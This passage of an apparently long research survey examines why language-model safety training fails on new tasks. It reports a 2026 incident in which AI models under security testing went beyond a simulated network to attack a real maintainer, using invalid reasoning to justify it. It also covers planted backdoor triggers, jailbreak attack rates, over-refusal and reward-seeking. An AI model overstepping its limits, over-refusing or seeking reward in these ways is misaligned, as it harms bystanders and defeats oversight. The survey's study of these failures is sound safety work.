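which is the most that the teacher's rule can change for a given change in the task. They prove that, under certain technical conditions, this constant can be arbitrarily larger for the safe teacher than for the unsafe one. A rule that changes more sharply is generally harder to learn from examples.

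The experiments are important because the constant describes only the worst pair of tasks, so a rule could be simple almost everywhere and still have a large constant. Slutzky and colleagues trained agents to imitate safe and unsafe teachers on the control problem, on flying a simulated quadcopter, and on business tasks involving customer records. The agent in the business tasks was a Llama 3.2 language model. In all three settings, the two teachers were about equally easy to imitate on the training tasks, but the safe teacher was considerably harder to imitate on new tasks.

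Each agent was scored on how far its actions differed from its own teacher's, not on how much harm it caused. An agent that acts differently from a safe teacher isn't necessarily dangerous, since it might be doing the task in a different but safe way.

If the argument is right, safety can fail on a new task even when training has affected every relevant part of the model, because the agent learned a rule from examples too sparse to show where the rule changes. The argument should apply less to habits that are the same in every task, such as asking before deleting a file. For those, the safe rule may be simpler than the unsafe one.

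### Safety gains that last

Models seem able to learn to check before acting. Plaut used DPO to train four open models for safety on half of the ToolEmu tasks, and their safety improved greatly on the other half. Both halves came from the same benchmark, so this doesn't show how well the behaviour would carry over to very different tasks.

Plaut then trained the safer models for helpfulness, expecting this to undo most of the gain. To measure how much survived, Plaut defined

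$$\mathrm{Persistence}=\frac{\mathrm{Safety}(S,H)-\mathrm{Safety}(H)}{\mathrm{Safety}(S)-\mathrm{Safety}(H)},$$

where $S$ is a model trained only for safety, $H$ is one trained only for helpfulness, and $S,H$ is one trained for safety first and helpfulness second. If these models scored 2.5, 1.3 and 2.3 for safety, persistence would be $1.0/1.2$, or 83%. The actual average was 84%, with individual models between 64% and 105%. In the reverse order, only 4% to 11% of the gain in helpfulness survived later safety training.

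This contrasts with the many studies in which harmless fine-tuning weakened refusal in chat. One reason may be that the helpfulness data didn't oppose safety. Plaut removed all mention of safety from the instructions for scoring helpfulness, and the safety and helpfulness scores were almost uncorrelated in the training data ($R^2=0.01$). The second stage therefore put little consistent pressure on the models to become less safe. Training on a chat dataset in which every example shows a model complying, however, steadily pushes the model away from refusal.

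Plaut also can't rule out that the helpfulness training was ineffective, since it raised helpfulness only slightly in the safety-trained models. Across all the trained models, gains in safety correlated with losses in helpfulness ($R^2=0.77$), even though the data included agents that did well on both. Perhaps the models learned mainly to act less, which would make them safer on new tasks without teaching them to recognise new risks.

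### An attack during a security test

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measured how well several models could break into a simulated computer network. AISI deliberately gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 internet access and ran it without the usual safeguards against hacking. The model went beyond the simulated network and tried to attack a real software maintainer unconnected to the test. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports no real-world harm. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs.

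During the attack, Mythos 5 described the maintainer as a simulated part of the exercise. To find out whether this mistake explained its behaviour, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident in a simulator without internet access. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to include up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. They then either let the model continue the task or asked it directly about the situation.

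With about four edits, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be out of scope and harm a real person. But even with all 16 edits, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the summary also included a section telling it not to attack, it continued in only three of 25. The facts alone should have been enough to stop it, and a 12% failure rate with an explicit prohibition is still alarming.

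Six of the seven models in the main comparison frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. But when Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear mismatch between answers and actions in just three models, Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

They also built 100 new scenarios to see how common such attacks were. Mythos 5 attempted the final stage of an attack in 60% of runs. The rate was much lower for later Anthropic models, at 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and 0% for Opus 5.5. Among OpenAI's models, it rose from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra.

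Neither trend is easy to interpret. The later Anthropic models suspected far more often that they were in an alignment test, so they might behave worse when they don't suspect one. GPT-6 Astra usually concluded that its tool results were fabricated, so it may have attacked because it thought nothing was real. When GPT-5.5 didn't complete an attack, its reasoning mainly cited practical obstacles rather than harm, which makes its 0% less reassuring.

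### Whether task pressure is enough

Simple ignorance cannot explain the mismatch between what Mythos 5 answered and what it did, because the model had the information and could draw the right conclusion from it. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues found that models deep in a harmful answer can still recognise the harm when something prompts them to check. Safety training covers direct questions about right and wrong very well, but Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that it may generalise less well to long, difficult tasks.

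But the model's drive to finish the task could produce the same results even if safety training reached every region. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model holds back when a harm signal exceeds this drive. The signal starts at 1, and each of the 16 edits adds 0.125, so it ends at 3. When someone asks a direct question, the drive is only 1.5, and the answer changes after four edits. During the task the drive is 4, so the model attacks even after all 16 edits. An explicit prohibition adds another 2, which raises the signal to 5, and the model usually stops. This example reproduces the main results with one safety mechanism that works everywhere but is sometimes outweighed by the drive to finish the task.

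The models' reasoning only partly fits this account. Mythos 5 often justified its attacks with bad arguments, such as taking the maintainer's use of AI coding tools as a sign that the maintainer was an AI. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have allowed the attack to go ahead. Random errors should sometimes have supported the opposite conclusion, so the drive to finish seems to have distorted the model's judgement as well as outweighing it.

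Many other runs, however, showed no visible conflict. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. If the models didn't consider harm in the remaining runs, their trained caution was never triggered, so the task didn't have to override it. But written reasoning can be incomplete, so the models may have considered harm without mentioning it.

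Researchers with access to the weights could test whether the task overrode the trained response or never triggered it. They could compare the harm and refusal signals at the moment the model acts with the same signals when it answers a question. They could also make the task easier or offer a legitimate way to finish it. If pressure to finish the task is the cause, attacks should then become rarer even though the maintainer and the evidence of harm stay the same.

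Even if pressure is the cause, it may result from the choice of training data. Developers train agents on large numbers of long tasks and reward them for finishing. If giving up is the right decision in only a few of those tasks, training will often put agents under this pressure but strengthen only their tendency to continue. A situation can therefore be very common in training as a whole but rare in safety training.

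## Training methods meant to widen the reach

If safety training fails because its examples never produce some of a model's internal states, training on examples that do produce them should make the model safer in those states. Recovery training did this for states deep in a harmful answer. Other methods try to cover unfamiliar states more generally, so their results also test this explanation. A fair test needs a control model with a similar amount of ordinary safety training, because any extra training might strengthen refusal, whichever states it covers. It also needs harmless requests, to check that the model does not resist jailbreaks just by refusing everything.

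### Training against the worst change to an activation

Latent adversarial training disturbs a model's activations during training and teaches it to behave well anyway. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, split the network at one layer. The early part $f$ turns an input $x_i$ into activations, and the later part $g$ turns those into an output. Training then solves

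$$\min_\theta\sum_i\;\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon}\;L\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big).$$

The inner maximisation searches for the change $\delta_i$, no longer than $\epsilon$, that most increases the loss on the correct answer $y_i$. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights to lower the loss despite that change. Developers don't need a prompt that causes the bad state, and the search can reach states that no prompt would produce.

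Searching for the worst change is much more efficient than trying random ones. If refusal depends on a score $w\cdot h$, where $h$ is the activation, the worst change of length $\epsilon$ lowers the score by $\epsilon\|w\|$. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random change of the same length, such as a random steering vector, typically moves the score only 1/64 as much. A model that withstands the worst change should therefore withstand much longer random ones, though not 64 times longer in practice, because a real network isn't linear over such distances.

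Casper and colleagues planted triggers in several models and then trained them on clean data. In an image classifier, training with latent changes improved the trade-off between robustness and ordinary accuracy 68% more than training with input changes for one kind of trigger, but only 1.5% more for another. In Llama-2-7B-chat, eight trigger words each set off a string of nonsense. Latent changes removed this behaviour more effectively with one training dataset, but changes to the token embeddings (the vectors that enter the first layer) were more effective with another. Both methods strengthened the triggers in some runs. Latent training searches for the change that most damages the ordinary answer, and that change may produce a state very different from the one a trigger produces.

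Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, gave the search a target. For each harmful request, it looks for the change that makes a particular harmful answer $\tilde y_i$ most likely:

$$\delta_i^*=\arg\min_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon}L\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),\,\tilde y_i\big).$$

The outer step then trains the model to refuse despite $\delta_i^*$. They changed activations in four layers, at the tokens of the request only. For Llama 3 8B, an automated judge counted these shares of attacks as successful:

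| Attack | Original chat model | Ordinary refusal training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 8.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Rewording by another model | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Harmful opening to the response | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Optimised text in the prompt | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many examples plus optimised text | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0% |

Ordinary refusal training accounts for most of the improvement in several rows. It penalized harmful answers as well as rewarding refusals, which may be why it helped against harmful openings. It didn't help against rewording, but adversarial training did. The adversarial column combines latent changes with similar changes to the token embeddings, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the latent changes. The absolute rates may also be too high, since Sheshadri and colleagues estimate that in some cases most of the successes the judge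 recorded were false positives.

These results suggest that earlier safety training fell short partly because it didn't reach some internal states, since training on new states made the model safer against attacks it had not trained on. They don't prove this, because a model that refuses despite a push to its internal states has probably also learned to refuse ordinary requests by a wider margin. That margin would help even if earlier training had already reached those states.

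The method used nine times as much computation as ordinary refusal training, while another method, which searches for jailbreak text during training, used over 6,500 times as much. Llama 3's MMLU score fell from 63.8% to 61.3%, and the model still complied with 99.8% of harmless requests written in the same style as the harmful ones.

### Planted triggers and the limits of the bound

Sheshadri and colleagues tried to repair five models that other researchers had trained to give harmful answers after a secret trigger. The repair did not use the triggers. They scored the answers with a reward model that gave safer answers higher scores. In four of the models, the average score with the trigger present was −8.6 before repair, −4.7 after DPO, and 2.0 after DPO with latent adversarial training. Without the trigger, the repaired models scored about 4.1. In the fifth model, DPO alone strengthened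 the trigger's effect, but DPO with latent adversarial training removed most of it.

So training can change a triggered state even when the trigger never appears in training. But this evidence doesn't fully support Sheshadri and colleagues' claim that their method solves the problem posed by *Sleeper Agents*, because they knew roughly what the planted behaviour was and targeted their search at it. A developer who doesn't suspect a particular behaviour can't target it, and the untargeted search that Casper and colleagues used had mixed results on Llama-2.

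The training objective also doesn't cover changes longer than $\epsilon$. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) tested one much larger change, removing the refusal direction at every layer. They applied it to Llama-2-7B-chat and to two versions of it, one trained against changes in the fourth layer (the latent version) and one against changes to the token embeddings. After the removal, the original model refused 20.4% of harmful requests, the latent version 16.9% and the embedding version 38.1%. Latent training gave no extra protection here, although the gap between the latent version and the original model could easily be chance.

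Latent training may even have made refusal easier to remove. Abbas and colleagues measured how activations differed between harmful and harmless requests. Two directions accounted for about 74% of the variation in these differences in the latent version, compared with about 54% in the original. The refusal direction from the latent version also weakened refusal in the other two models more than their own directions did. Training that protected behaviour against bounded changes therefore seems to have concentrated refusal in fewer directions, where anyone with access to the weights could find it.

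Harmful knowledge can survive this training too. When Sheshadri and colleagues used ordinary methods to make a model forget hazardous biology and cybersecurity, retraining on two examples recovered 75% of the lost performance on average. With latent adversarial training it recovered 60%, so the forgetting was more durable, but most of the knowledge still came back. They also found that a question framed as history, much like the past-tense requests described earlier, could still mislead their refusal-trained Llama 3. The model may not treat such a question as harmful, so practice at refusing despite disturbances wouldn't necessarily help.

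### Redirecting harmful representations

Circuit breakers work on the model's representation of harmful content. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, trained models with a loss of the form

$$L=c_s\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\cos(h_0(x_s),h(x_s))\big)+c_r\,\|h_0(x_r)-h(x_r)\|_2 ,$$

where $h_0$ gives the original model's activations and $h$ those of the model in training. On harmful text $x_s$, the first term pushes the new activations away from the old ones until the two are perpendicular. On ordinary text $x_r$, the second term holds them in place. The weights $c_s$ and $c_r$ set the balance. Because the harmful text includes whole answers, training visits states deep in a harmful response, which ordinary refusals never do. A model that enters such a state should lose the thread of its answer, often producing nonsense instead of a refusal.

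Zou and colleagues reported that this cut harmful compliance by roughly 90% across a range of attacks on two open models. In a later comparison, *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (Hu, Datla and colleagues, 2026) found that a Llama-3.1-8B model with this training gave harmful answers to 5.5% of plain requests. The average was 4.7% for unusual writing styles, 4.7% for persuasion and 7.5% for other languages. These similar rates are consistent with a defence that responds more to harmful content than to the form of a request.

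Stronger attacks showed that the defences were less robust than originally claimed. Schwinn and Geisler (2024) adjusted an attack on the token embeddings, which requires access to the weights, and broke the published models every time. Li, Han and colleagues (2024) had people attempt jailbreaks over several turns of conversation, which doesn't require that access. They succeeded more than 70% of the time against defences for which automated attacks had reported success rates in the single digits.

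The first term of the circuit-breaker loss applies only to activations from the harmful text in the training set. If a conversation leads to a harmful answer through activations that differ enough from these, the model may not have learned to break off. Circuit breakers therefore need examples of every kind of harmful content instead of every kind of request, which is probably a smaller set but still open-ended.

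### Learning reasons instead of examples

A model that learns why a request is harmful might apply the reason to requests unlike its training examples. Guan, Joglekar and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI used a method called deliberative alignment to train reasoning models to recall a written safety policy and work out how it applies before answering. A version trained on ordinary English requests also resisted encoded and non-English jailbreaks well. This is good evidence that refusal carried over to new forms, but it doesn't show that training on examples without reasons would have worked less well.

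Hu and colleagues made that comparison more directly. They trained four base models on safe answers, either alone or with written reasoning before each answer, and tested them on 20 jailbreak methods. The table shows the share of harmful responses:

| Base model | Plain requests, answers only | Plain requests, with reasons | Other languages, answers only | Other languages, with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
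| Llama-2-7B | 43.9% | 14.1% | 50.3% | 7.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 21.1% | 13.4% | 15.5% | 7.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.8% | 10.2% | 15.6% | 5.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 52.1% | 9.6% | 52.9% | 8.2% |

Reasons also helped with plain requests, so much of the gain came from models refusing more reliably, not from refusing more kinds of requests. To isolate wider reach, we can compare the proportional reductions in harmful responses. In Llama-3.1-8B, reasons cut harmful responses by 39% for plain requests and 68% for requests in other languages. The reduction was larger for other languages in all four models, though only barely in Mistral. No other kind of jailbreak consistently showed a larger reduction than plain requests did. Reasons made two of the models slightly more vulnerable to persuasion. We can learn little from encoded requests, since even the base models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5%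 of them, presumably because they could rarely decode them.

Part of the benefit came without safety examples. In three of the four models Hu and colleagues trained, ordinary tasks with written reasoning led to roughly half as many harmful responses in other languages as ordinary tasks without it. Perhaps the model restates a foreign-language request in English while reasoning, and the English version triggers a refusal that the model can already produce. But general reasoning ability isn't enough, since two versions of Microsoft's Phi-4 trained specifically to reason did significantly worse on the same safety tests.

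Alignment-weighted DPO builds on this training by treating the reasoning and the final answer separately. For each pair of responses, a judge scores how harmful each part is. If the reasoning parts differ by $d_r$ and the answers by $d_a$, the loss is

$$L=\frac{d_r}{d_r+d_a}\,L_{\mathrm{DPO}}^{\mathrm{reasoning}}+\frac{d_a}{d_r+d_a}\,L_{\mathrm{DPO}}^{\mathrm{answer}} .$$

For example, when the answers differ three times as much as the reasoning, the answer gets three quarters of the weight. This weighting targets cases where the reasoning is right but the answer is harmful, or the reverse. These two kinds of cases made up only about 15% of failures, so a model rarely wrote that a request was harmful and then complied anyway.

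In Llama-3.1-8B, the average rate of harmful responses was 0.8% with alignment-weighted DPO and 1.0% with plain DPO. The gap was much wider for Llama-2 in other languages, at 4.1% against 26.4%. But the plain DPO models appear to have started from safety training that didn't include reasons, so including them could explain that gap better than the weighting does. Hu and colleagues also made the trained models skip their reasoning and report that the models stayed safe, which suggests that training changed the answers themselves as well as adding a useful reasoning step before them.

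Hu and colleagues argue that ordinary refusal is shallow because it doesn't depend on reasoning. To show this, they disabled the attention heads (separate units within an attention step) whose activations best distinguished true from false answers to reasoning problems. Linear probes could then no longer make that distinction, but they still separated safe from unsafe answers almost perfectly. With the heads intact, the probes could already separate safe from unsafe answers in nearly every layer, so the safety task may have been too easy to require those heads. Judging a request that hides its purpose might require them.

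### Refusing too much

Wider refusal has a cost if it also reaches harmless requests. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, measured this over-refusal with 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. They trained three base models on the data from Hu and colleagues, with and without reasons, and also tried ORPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference model. They tested two sets of attacks, 2,000 varied jailbreaks and 420 prompts that used six standard disguises or none:

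| Model and training | Harmful: varied jailbreaks | Harmful: standard disguises | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, answers only | 47.8% | 34.3% | 59.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, with reasons | 45.3% | 6.7% | 42.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ORPO | 21.8% | 1.2% | 34.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B, answers only | 44.2% | 31.0% | 36.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B, with reasons | 38.6% | 7.9% | 0.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B, ORPO | 3.4% | 0.0% | 31.6% |
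| Qwen3-8B, answers only | 35.3% | 7.4% | 62.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, with reasons | 36.6% | 4.3% | 24.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, ORPO | 18.8% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

Trained on answers only, Llama avoided a harmful answer to 52% of the varied jailbreaks but refused 60% of the harmless prompts, compared with 6% for its base model. This spread of refusal to harmless prompts matches the earlier finding by Lu and colleagues that refusal spreads to whatever the model represents similarly. The models trained on answers only did worse than the ORPO models on both measures, so over-refusal isn't simply a side effect of making a model safer.

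Training with explanations reduced over-refusal in all three models, with the largest drop in Gemma. But it helped much less against the varied jailbreaks than against the standard disguises, and in Qwen it didn't help against the varied ones at all. So explanations seem to make refusal more selective and extend it to some new forms of harmful request, but not to new forms in general.

ORPO's results are harder to compare with the others. ORPO used 11,179 pairs of good and bad answers to safety prompts, apparently without the 16,000 ordinary instructions in the other models' data. Ordinary instructions teach a model when not to refuse, so leaving them out could explain some of ORPO's resistance to jailbreaks as well as its over-refusal. The measurements are also noisy. When Nguyen and colleagues ran one ORPO model twice on 256 harmless prompts, its responses to 7% of them changed from refusal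 to compliance.

### Three goals that conflict

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that none of these methods achieves three goals at once: spreading refusal across many components, making the model safer without loss of ability, and allowing small corrections to its safety behaviour. In the Llama model trained on answers only, a single attention head near the output had the dominant effect on refusal. In Gemma with ORPO, many components had similar effects. This redundancy should make refusal harder to disable, but it also makes it harder to adjust. Changing one head in the Gemma model made over-refusal worse, perhaps because other components compensated or because the change damaged the model.

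Broader corrections worked better in Gemma, where steering whole layers away from refusal cut ORPO's over-refusal from 31.2% to 20.4% with little increase in harmful answers. In Llama, by contrast, mild steering towards refusal reduced accuracy on 200 exam questions from 35.5% to 16.5%, and stronger steering reduced it to zero.

The conflict is a pattern across nine trained models and doesn't prove that the goals are incompatible. For training with reasons, Nguyen and colleagues base their argument partly on the extra computation needed to generate longer answers, which isn't one of the three goals. Gemma trained with reasons came fairly close to meeting the three goals, with almost no over-refusal and a clear response to steering. But it scored 40% to 44% on the exam questions, compared with 53% to 55% for the version trained on answers only, so its gain in safety may have come with a real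 loss of ability.

### Teaching safety during pretraining

Developers could also add safety material to the pretraining data, while the model is still learning the concepts involved. Rare concepts appear far more often in pretraining because the dataset is so much larger. A concept that occurs once in a million tokens appears about ten times in a fine-tuning set of ten million tokens, but about a million times in a pretraining set of a trillion. If some of those passages also explain why a use of the concept is dangerous, the model could learn the concept and the danger together.

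Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested a related idea in *Alignment Pretraining* by pretraining 6.9-billion-parameter models on different amounts of text about how AI systems behave. Extra text about well-behaved AI lowered the rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 9%, and extra text about misaligned AI raised it. The differences shrank but didn't disappear after the models all received the same later training. This is good evidence that pretraining affects an assistant's conduct, but the models were choosing between described actions, which is different from refusing harmful requests in practice. The earlier experiment in which safety material late in pretraining made refusal more durable is more direct evidence about refusal.

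Early training may matter because reinforcement learning amplifies what a model already does. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* shows that, in the simplest case, a rewarded behaviour with probability $p$ becomes more likely at a rate proportional to $p^2(1-p)^2$. One factor of $p(1-p)$ comes from the size of the gradient, and the other from how much a step along that gradient changes the probability. A behaviour that starts at 10% therefore grows about 80 times as fast as one that starts at 1%. If pretraining makes caution slightly more common in unfamiliar situations, later training can reinforce it much faster.

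### Varied environments and the traits they spread

Making reinforcement learning more varied to cover unfamiliar situations can spread bad traits as well as good ones. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, presents a mathematical framework for the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking, in which a model works out what its grader will reward and does that, whatever the developers intended.

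Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that training consists of 100,000 attempts. In each environment, the model uses a trick that works only there in 10% of attempts and tries reward-seeking in 0.1%, and both succeed whenever they are used. With a single environment, training rewards the trick 10,000 times and reward-seeking 100 times. With 1,000 environments of 100 attempts each, training rewards each trick only 10 times but still rewards reward-seeking 100 times in total. Reward-seeking is rewarded as often as each trick at 100 environments, or at 1,000 if it is ten times rarer at the start.

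*Physics of RL*, which presents an earlier toy model, reaches a similar conclusion. In that model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate if the training environments are varied enough, and the boundary for this is roughly a straight line on logarithmic scales. Evidence from real models is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI found that versions of OpenAI's o3 with more reinforcement learning favored their grader's preferences more when these conflicted with those of users or developers. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model, and found no such effect, possibly because Olmo's training was too short or too uniform. Neither experiment isolates the effect of variety, because neither varied the number of environments while holding everything else fixed.

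Variety should favour good general habits for the same reason, if training rewards them everywhere. OpenAI trained a model on realistic scenarios that called for traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction, and the model improved on several other tests of alignment. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results on OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B. After 100 training steps, the model behaved better in subject areas left out of training and held up better when prompted to adopt a bad persona. The gains were much weaker on other models, which Samyani and Jozdien attribute to the quality of their training data and to newer models having less room to improve.

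Better behavior in new areas doesn't by itself rule out reward-seeking. If the grader always rewards honesty, an honest model and a reward-seeking model behave alike during training, no matter how varied the environments are. To tell them apart, researchers would have to include situations where the model believes its grader will score a dishonest answer higher. If the grader makes mistakes in those situations during training, it will reward the reward-seeking model more than the honest one.
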